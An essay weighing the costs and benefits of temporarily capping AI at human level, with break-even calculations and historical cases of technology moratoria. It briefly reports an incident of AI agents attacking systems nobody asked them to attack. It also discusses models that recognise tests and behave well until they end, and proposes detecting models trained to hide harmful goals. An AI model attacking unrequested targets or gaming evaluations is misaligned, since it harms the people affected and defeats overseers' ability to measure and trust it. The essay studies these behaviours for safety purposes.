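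Greenblatt expects that without a slowdown, AI could go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them in less than a year. Developers might then have only a few months to work on safety with human-level systems, and might devote about 7% of their effort to it. Two years with 70% of their effort on safety would give them roughly ten times as long, at ten times the share of effort. He also responds to Barnett's point about feedback, arguing that if AI improved that quickly, people would have no time to learn from one system before the next arrived.

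That reply is strong if AI progresses as fast as Greenblatt expects. If AI took a decade to go from human level to far beyond it, developers would have time to learn without a cap. Greenblatt accepts this, and would slow development only if the transition would otherwise take less than about two and a half years. But neither he nor Barnett had data on how much risk a pause would remove. Greenblatt wrote that a factor of two "feels about right", and Barnett acknowledged that he had said little to justify his own view.

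The result of the break-even test depends heavily on the starting estimates. Barnett put the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4%. If that were the risk of launching now, a two-year delay would have to reduce it to below 2.5% to be worthwhile. Halving the risk would be enough, but cutting it by a third would fall just short. A five-year cap would have to reduce the risk to below 0.3%, so Barnett could reject such a cap even if he agreed that it would halve the risk.

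Greenblatt estimated a 30% chance of a takeover, which he thought would be about as bad for people alive today as the death of three fifths of them. The risk is therefore roughly equivalent to an 18% chance that everyone dies. A five-year cap would have to reduce that 18% to below 14.9% to justify the delay, so halving it to 9% would easily be enough.

### Keeping the option to slow down

Carlsmith calculates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it removes between 0.1 and 1 percentage points of risk. The lower figure comes from the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity's future, and the upper from ordinary deaths. He thinks safety research could quite easily remove that much risk each year for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

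Carlsmith is even more confident that societies should be able to slow down if they find stronger evidence that they need to, which he calls "building the brakes". Some opponents of slowing down admit that humanity might need more time to survive. Carlsmith says their position, if humanity does need that time, amounts to "our plan is to die".

An example shows what the option is worth. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. Launching now carries a 2% risk if it is easy and a 38% risk if it is hard. A five-year cap would halve the risk in either case.

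| Policy | Chance that a person alive today lives to see a successful launch |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 80.0% |
| Cap AI for five years in both cases | 86.7% |
| Cap AI only if alignment proves hard | 88.0% |

The difference between the last two rows, applied to 8.3 billion people, is about 110 million lives. This assumes that researchers can tell the two cases apart in time and that governments have already prepared the means to impose a cap, which they can do without delaying any cures.

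Carlsmith also thinks some supporters of restraint sometimes treat it as worthwhile even at a risk of 1% or less, without asking how fast safety is improving. Some would keep a restriction until researchers had something like a formal proof of safety. The break-even test supports his criticism if only people alive today are counted, because waiting to remove the last fraction of a percent of risk could lead to more deaths than it prevents. Someone who gives great weight to future generations could reasonably ask for much more safety.

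Delay can also add dangers, which raise p₁. If companies stockpile chips and improve their algorithms during a cap, AI could advance very suddenly when the cap ends. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that pace, it would fall about 180-fold in five years, although he expects algorithms to improve more slowly if a cap limits experiments. He also worries that enforcing restraint could concentrate power or help authoritarian countries catch up, and that other technologies could become more dangerous in the meantime. The chance that a cap never ends also counts against it. If these dangers added two percentage points of risk to a five-year cap, safety work would have to bring a 20% risk below about 15% to justify the delay.

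### Measuring the rate of safety progress

Nobody has measured how fast the probability of catastrophe falls with each year of safety research, and that probability can't be observed directly because no one has launched superhuman AI. The rates in Bostrom's and Binder's models are assumptions, and Greenblatt's and Barnett's figures are personal judgments.

Researchers' impressions can also change quickly. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes a poll in which an OpenAI employee asked whether models had become more or less aligned over the past year. Researchers sounded optimistic, but much of that optimism disappeared a few weeks later, when they learned of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. A single incident is poor evidence of a year's trend, but researchers had no agreed measure of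 alignment to check it against.

A cap would make progress in safety easier to measure, because evaluators could compare safety methods on equally capable systems. Each year they could train a new copy of the same model with the latest safety methods, test it in thousands of situations its developers had never seen, and count how often it did something seriously harmful. If the failure rate fell from 8% to 7.2% in a year, the new methods would have reduced failures on that test by 10%.

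Continuing a cap can be worthwhile for a much smaller improvement than that. At a 20% risk, another year is worth the delay if safety improves by about 3%, which would reduce an 8% failure rate only to 7.76%. Reliably detecting a change that small would take about 200,000 tests of each copy. Evaluators could automate most of the tests, but they would need many different situations, because repeating the same few would reveal little.

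A model might recognize the tests and behave well until they ended. To measure how often evaluators would miss this, one team could secretly train some models to hide harmful goals, and a second team could try to identify those models. If the second team missed half of them one year and a quarter the next, evaluators would be getting better at detecting deception.

Neither test would show whether safety methods that work at human level also work on a superhuman system. Researchers could get some evidence by developing methods on a weaker model and applying them unchanged to the strongest model the cap allows. If a method halved failures in the weaker model but cut them by only a tenth in the stronger one, the measured rate would greatly overstate how much safer a superhuman launch had become.

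## Temporary limits on technology that lasted, and what they suggest about AI

The break-even test assumes that a five-year cap ends after five years. If the cap became hard to lift, people could wait decades for the benefits of superhuman AI or never get them. Governments and scientists have restricted other technologies, sometimes for a stated period, and what happened to those limits gives some idea of whether a temporary cap on AI would end.

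### Nuclear power after accidents

On 14 March 2011, three days after a tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, the German chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium on her plan to run Germany's reactors for longer. The next day she said that the seven oldest would shut down while experts checked their safety. An eighth was already out of service, and none of the eight restarted. That summer, parliament voted to close the other nine by the end of 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023.

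Many Germans had opposed nuclear power long before Fukushima. An earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002, and Merkel had postponed the closures only a few months before the accident. The experts who checked the reactors found no urgent reason to close them, but a separate ethics commission advised Germany to give up nuclear power within ten years.

Coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. In their 2022 published version, they put the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from these deaths. They concluded that the phase-out would be worthwhile only if nuclear accidents were far more likely or more harmful than the evidence suggests.

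Italy's limit on nuclear power also began as a temporary one. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and their government halted the construction of new plants for about five years. It closed the last working reactors in 1990 and later extended the halt indefinitely. When another government tried to revive nuclear power, 94% of voters rejected the plan in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima disaster.

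A 1976 California law bars the state from licensing new nuclear plants until the federal government has approved a proven way to permanently dispose of the most radioactive waste. In 2025, no method had been approved and the law was still in force. A cap on AI that lasts until scientists agree that superhuman AI is safe could also remain for decades because its condition hasn't been met.

The research group AI Impacts explains in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* how limits on nuclear power also made the technology less attractive. At first, each doubling of nuclear capacity made new plants cheaper to build. From about 1970, regulation and protests reduced the number of new plants, so engineers learned more slowly how to build them cheaply and safely. The high price then became another reason not to build plants. A cap on AI at human level would cause less of this problem,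 because developers could keep using and improving the systems it allowed.

### Engineered crops and Golden Rice

In June 1999, five EU governments announced that they would block approvals of new genetically modified crops until the EU had rules for labelling them and tracing them through the food supply. The EU approved none between October 1998 and May 2004. The moratorium ended once the new rules took effect.

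Farmers gained little from the change. Several governments kept national bans, and a 2015 law let countries ban farmers from growing engineered crops that the EU had approved, which more than half of them did. In 2025, the only engineered crop on European farms was a type of insect-resistant maize that the EU had approved in 1998. Julian Park and colleagues estimated in 2011 that European farmers were losing between €443 million and €929 million a year because they could not grow engineered crops.

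Of these cases, the delay of Golden Rice may have done the most harm to health. In 2000, the biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer reported that they had engineered rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills children in countries where people eat little besides rice. Approval took decades, even though no government imposed a temporary ban, while Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the rice.

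Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated India's losses from the delay in approving Golden Rice. They treated approval as a decision that a government can postpone while it learns more, and calculated that the rice's drawbacks must have seemed equivalent to at least $199 million a year to justify waiting. They estimated the health loss at about 1.4 million life years over a decade, counting years lost to early death and, at a lower weight, years spent blind or ill. That is equivalent to about 24,000 children each dying sixty years early.

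Critics doubted that the rice would have helped so much. *Genetically Modified Plants*, a review of attitudes to such crops, reports that the activist Vandana Shiva calculated that an adult would have to eat more than two kilograms of it a day to get enough vitamin A. That was a reasonable complaint about the first version, but later versions contained up to 35 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, according to *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants*. That was enough to make a real difference.

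Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that much of the delay to Golden Rice had technical causes. Plant breeders had struggled to put the new trait into local varieties without lowering their yields. Vitamin A capsules already protected many children, so the benefit of the rice depended on how many children the capsules didn't reach. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied to their critics that misguided regulation had still caused the loss of millions of healthy life years. Even if breeding problems explain half of the delay, the other half would still account for about 700,000 life years lost in India.

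Some supporters of the rice used language as strong as Andreessen's charge of murder. One called the delay a "silent holocaust", according to *From disagreements to dialogue*, an analysis of the debate. But opponents of the rice have kept winning. *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms* reports that the Philippines approved the rice for farming and food in 2021, and that a court ordered a halt in 2024. Farmers there had harvested about 100 tonnes by then.

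China held back its own engineered rice, Bt rice, which resists insects and so lets farmers use less pesticide. Regulators certified it as safe in 2009, but the government still kept it off the market for political reasons. Jin, Drabik and colleagues (2019), in *The Cost of Postponement of Bt Rice Commercialization in China*, estimated the loss from the delay at $12 billion a year.

### Psychedelic research and supersonic flight

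Between 1950 and the mid-1960s, psychiatrists published more than a thousand papers on LSD and similar drugs, covering about 40,000 patients. In 1970, the US Congress put these drugs in Schedule I, the strictest class of controlled substances, on the grounds that people were likely to abuse them and that they had no accepted medical use. A United Nations treaty extended similar controls to other countries the next year. Research remained legal, but scientists needed special licenses and funders lost interest, so trials in patients almost stopped until the 1990s. A drug can leave Schedule I if trials show that it is medically useful, but Schedule I makes those trials difficult to run.

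Nobody has a good estimate of what patients lost. In 2012, Teri Krebs and Pål-Ørjan Johansen pooled six early trials of LSD for alcoholism, with 536 patients. At the first follow-up, 59% of those who had taken LSD were doing better, compared with 38% of the others. The benefit seemed to fade within a year, and decades passed before anyone could test whether repeated doses would make it last.

Strict US controls on cannabis and MDMA began as temporary measures, though Congress did not present its 1970 controls on psychedelics that way. Congress placed cannabis in Schedule I while a commission studied the drug. In 1972, the commission recommended ending prosecution for possessing small amounts. President Nixon rejected the advice, and cannabis was still in Schedule I at the end of 2025. In 1985, the Drug Enforcement Administration used emergency powers granted by Congress to put MDMA in Schedule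 I for one year. After hearings, a judge recommended looser controls, but the agency made the strict ones permanent.

The US ban on civil supersonic flight over land had no end date. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced it in 1973 because sonic booms disturb people and can break windows. In a 1964 test over Oklahoma City, about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the booms. The FAA limited speed rather than noise, so even a quieter supersonic plane would have had to fly below the speed of sound over land. The ban stood for 52 years before President Trump ordered the FAA in June 2025 to repeal it and write a noise standard.

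There is no reliable estimate of what travelers lost to the US ban on civil supersonic flight over land. Concorde, the best-known supersonic airliner, burned so much fuel that few airlines wanted it, and it might have failed even without the ban. But the ban closed the large market for flights across the United States, which left manufacturers with little reason to develop anything better.

### Limits that ended

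In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked other scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared creating dangerous bacteria. Seven months later, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence of safety grew. Scientists used the technique to make human insulin in 1978, and the insulin reached patients in 1982. The pause therefore probably delayed treatments by months at most.

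Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, banned the riskier recombinant DNA experiments for three months in 1976 and extended the ban once. A panel of ordinary residents spent months questioning scientists and recommended allowing the work under additional safety rules. The city agreed in February 1977.

A longer pause began in October 2014, after accidents with dangerous germs at government laboratories. The White House stopped funding new gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious, and asked an advisory board to recommend how officials should judge such projects. In December 2017, the government adopted case-by-case review and the NIH lifted the pause. No one has measured what benefits, if any, the pause prevented, and many critics of these experiments think that stopping them made everyone safer. In May 2025, the White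 House paused funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again.

President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research in August 2001, because obtaining the cells destroys human embryos. Scientists could use federal money only for cell lines that already existed. The policy had no end date. Patients' groups campaigned against it, and Congress twice voted to loosen it, but Bush vetoed both bills. California's voters approved $3 billion for the state's own research. President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009. Researchers lost more than seven years of full federal support, but few treatments based on embryonic stem cells have reached patients since, so the delay has probably caused few deaths so far.

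A related limit has been in force since 1996, when Congress barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos. The ban is a clause in the annual budget and lasts only one year, but Congress has renewed it every time.

### What separates the two groups

| Limit | Introduced as temporary? | Organized users who wanted it lifted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German reactors, 2011 | Yes, for three months | Power companies, with little public support | Became permanent |
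| Italian reactors, 1987 | Yes, for about five years | Few | No reactors since 1990 |
| EU engineered crops, 1999 | Yes, until new rules | Seed companies and some farmers | Ended in 2004, but farmers still grow little |
| Golden Rice | No | Scientists, but few of the families it would help | Philippine approval in 2021, court halt in 2024 |
| Psychedelic research, 1970 | No | A few psychiatrists | Research slowly returned from the 1990s |
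| Supersonic flight, 1973 | No | Few until recently | Repeal ordered after 52 years |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes, until a conference | Biologists | Ended after seven months |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Yes, until a review | Virologists | Ended after three years, returned in 2025 |
| Stem-cell funding, 2001 | No | Patients and scientists | Ended after seven and a half years |

An end date seems to do little to keep a limit temporary. The German, Italian and MDMA limits all had one, but governments made them permanent. Congress has renewed its one-year ban on funding embryo research for three decades.

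A review works better if the reviewers have to write the rules that will replace the limit. The participants at Asilomar had that job, as did the board that advised on gain-of-function research. In Germany, one group of reviewers looked for urgent safety problems and another asked whether the country should use nuclear power at all. Politicians followed the second group.

The reviewers also need a way to end the limit. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the mid-1980s and to reconsider by 1990. Its scientists developed a method for setting safe catches, but lifting the suspension takes three quarters of the votes, and the countries in favor of lifting it have never had that many. A cap on AI that continued until a large majority of countries voted to end it could last as long.

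Organized users made the clearest difference in getting limits lifted. Biologists wanted to get back to their own experiments, and patients with Parkinson's disease or paralysis could explain on television what they hoped stem cells would do for them. The children who might have benefited from Golden Rice had no similar way to campaign. Nor did Germans who would later die from air pollution, because nobody can tell which deaths the pollution caused. The successful campaigns also concerned narrow limits, which let scientists keep working in the same field, so they knew what they were missing and could complain.

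Competition from abroad did less to end these limits than one might expect. Germany closed its reactors while neighboring France got most of its electricity from nuclear power. Europe kept its limits on engineered crops even though its farmers compete with Americans who grow them. Supporters of stem-cell research warned that scientists would leave for Britain or Singapore, but American patients probably did more to change the policy.

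AI Impacts points out that people blame regulators for approving something harmful but rarely for refusing something useful, even if the refusal leads to many deaths. Past harms also have a lasting influence. Opponents of nuclear power still bring up Fukushima, and opponents of trials that deliberately infect volunteers still bring up the Tuskegee study, in which US officials left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. A cap that governments imposed after an AI disaster would therefore probably be harder to lift than one they imposed as a precaution.

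### Why these cases can't give a probability

Most of these limits are famous because they lasted or caused an argument. Many others probably ended quietly, so the share of famous limits that lasted is weak evidence of how likely a new one is to last.

AI Impacts has tried to collect cases more systematically through its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for people or organizations that could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last updated in 2023, lists three cases that AI Impacts had investigated and eleven that it had not. The three it investigated are nuclear power, trials that infect volunteers, and geoengineering (artificially cooling the planet). AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.

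The collection is good evidence that societies can forgo very large benefits for a long time. It can't show how often they do, because it includes only technologies that people resisted. To estimate the chance that a temporary limit becomes entrenched, researchers would have to list every such limit in the year it began and then check which ones ended on time.

American national emergencies come closer to a complete list. Since 1976, each one has lapsed after a year unless the president renewed it. Presidents had declared about 90 by 2025, and roughly half were still in force. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. But most of them impose sanctions on foreigners, who have little influence over American presidents, so these emergencies are a poor guide to whether a limit that affects everyone would last.

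A cap on AI should be easier to lift than most of the earlier limits, because more than a billion people use AI and some of the world's richest companies sell it. AI Impacts was unsure whether anyone could have collected most of the profit from geoengineering or nuclear power, whereas AI companies expect to profit from better models. But users would keep the models that a cap allowed, and they might not miss better ones they had never tried. Future patients whom a superhuman system could cure would be as hard to identify as the victims of German air pollution.

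### How a temporary cap could become permanent

Bostrom describes two ways people could keep postponing a launch without ever deciding to abandon it. In one, they act like a swimmer who wants to swim but hesitates at the edge of cold water. People tend to give immediate downsides far more weight than those even slightly later. Suppose launching superhuman AI brings 10 units of risk and worry at launch and 15 units of benefit later, and people count immediate downsides double. Launching today then looks like a loss of 5, while launching next year looks like a gain of 5. So they plan to launch next year, but when the date arrives they make the same calculation and postpone again.

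The other mechanism works even if everyone is consistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they have time to wait decades for a safer launch. By the time they are old enough to be in a hurry, younger people who also prefer to wait have replaced them.

Self-interest alone seems unlikely to make this second kind of delay permanent. Many politicians are in their late fifties, when roughly 1% of people die each year. If safety improves by 10% a year, Bostrom's timing formula implies that someone with that death rate should stop waiting once the risk falls to about 8%. A risk that starts at 20% would take around nine years to fall that far. The delay would become indefinite only if the people in charge were as healthy as 20-year-olds, or if they had other reasons to wait, such as fear of being blamed for a disaster.

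Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over when the postponement ends. If every country obeyed an agreement to stop, development could not continue anywhere, so nobody could see what they were missing. He considers a national moratorium less likely to become permanent, especially if officials adopt it for practical reasons rather than because a political movement has made the idea of superintelligence shameful.

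Some people would welcome a very long limit. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes one broad plan as a global pause, ideally lasting decades, during which people would either prepare for superintelligence or "fortify" the pause so that it could last indefinitely. If a cap's supporters disagree about whether it should ever end, those who want to keep it could join with people who have become used to it.

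Other proposals include a condition for ending the pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a pause in which one company stops training more capable models but resumes if its competitors don't follow. Because of this condition, the pause is unlikely to become permanent, but it might also end too soon to make a launch much safer.

### Would the investment come back?

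A cap could also last too long because developers were unable to restart, as wolajacy warned. In wolajacy's view, AI progress is driven by steadily improving chips and by fast-growing investment that depends on momentum. A pause would probably cause an AI winter, a period in which funding dries up, leaving only the improvement in chips to drive progress.

Suppose superhuman AI needs 100 times as much computing power as the largest training runs today. If more spending and better chips together increase computing power fourfold a year, developers will reach that level in a little over three years. If spending stops growing and only chips improve, doubling in performance every two years, it will take about 13 years. So a halt in spending growth could add about ten years to the delay.

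But wolajacy's two forces don't include algorithmic progress. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed every two years, a third of the pace that Carlsmith cites, the 13 years would shrink to fewer than seven. Investors might also return sooner than wolajacy expects. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, but recovered both times once the technology looked useful. After a cap, investors would already know that AI was useful, and many of the data centers would still exist.

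In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, thinks there is little danger that a stop would last for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. If AI is so valuable, she writes, people are "probably not going to forget about it". She also thinks those who fear a permanent stop assume that people today are much more capable of acting than people in the future will be. She admits she may be missing something.

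Grace is right that people would remember AI, and interest in a restricted technology can return quickly. AI Impacts describes how climate scientists avoided publishing on geoengineering until a journal editor broke the taboo in 2006. The number of papers then rose more than twentyfold within two years. But people also remembered nuclear power and Golden Rice, and the limits on those lasted because voters feared the technology, courts stopped it, or the people who would have gained had little influence.

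A limit can also last for decades without lasting "forever", as the limits on supersonic flight (52 years) and psychedelic research (more than twenty) did. A fifty-year cap on AI would be a brief delay on the impersonal view, but a disaster for people alive today, only about a third of whom would live to see it end. Grace's argument is therefore a much better answer to someone worried about humanity's long future than to a patient.

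### What a chance of permanence does to the break-even test

The earlier calculation found that a five-year cap must cut a 20% risk to below about 17% to repay its delay. Let q be the chance that the cap never ends. Someone who wants to live to see a successful launch now needs the cap to end as well, so the left side of the test is multiplied by 1 − q:

(1 − q) × (1 − p₁) × e^(−mD) > 1 − p₀

With a death rate of 0.75% a year, the risk at the end of a five-year cap must fall below these levels:

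| Risk of launching now | Cap certain to end | 1% chance it never ends | 5% chance | 10% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.1% | 47.6% | 45.4% | 42.3% | 35.1% |
| 30% | 27.3% | 26.6% | 23.5% | 19.3% | 9.2% |
| 20% | 16.9% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | Cannot repay |
| 10% | 6.6% | 5.6% | 1.6% | Cannot repay | Cannot repay |

At a 20% starting risk, a 10% chance of permanence means that the cap must reduce the risk to about 8% instead of 17%. It has to remove about 12 percentage points of risk, four times as many as before. Safety would have to improve by more than 17% a year, compared with 3.3% if the cap was certain to end. (Counting the 40 ordinary years that people would still live under a permanent cap changes the required level only from 7.7% to 8.4%.)

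The 10% is only an example, and the historical cases don't give a better estimate. They suggest that a very long cap is more likely than a permanent one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the cap lasts fifty years, and that a launch would be completely safe by then. About a third of people would live to see that launch, and the risk after five years would have to fall only to about 11.5%.

A permanent limit would be a much smaller loss if superhuman AI would add 20 years to people's lives instead of many centuries. In that case, at a 20% starting risk, a 10% chance that the limit becomes permanent would lower the required level from 20.7% to 19%. Someone who expects AI to end ageing therefore has far more reason to fear that a temporary limit will last than someone who expects it to cure a few more diseases.

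On the impersonal view, a five-year delay would lose almost no value, but a permanent cap would be nearly as great a loss as extinction. If the cap had a 10% chance of becoming permanent, it would have to reduce a 20% risk of extinction to about 11% to break even. But "permanent" here means lasting until humanity dies out, and none of the historical cases makes a chance as high as 10% seem likely.

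A cap that is easy to end is less likely to become permanent, but governments may also end it before a launch is safe enough. Suppose one version of a five-year cap lowers the risk from 20% to 7% and has a 10% chance of never ending. Another version lapses unless governments vote to renew it. It has only a 2% chance of never ending, but the risk is still 12% when it lapses. A person alive today would have an 81% chance of seeing a successful launch under the first version and 83% under the second, compared with 80% if the launch happened now.
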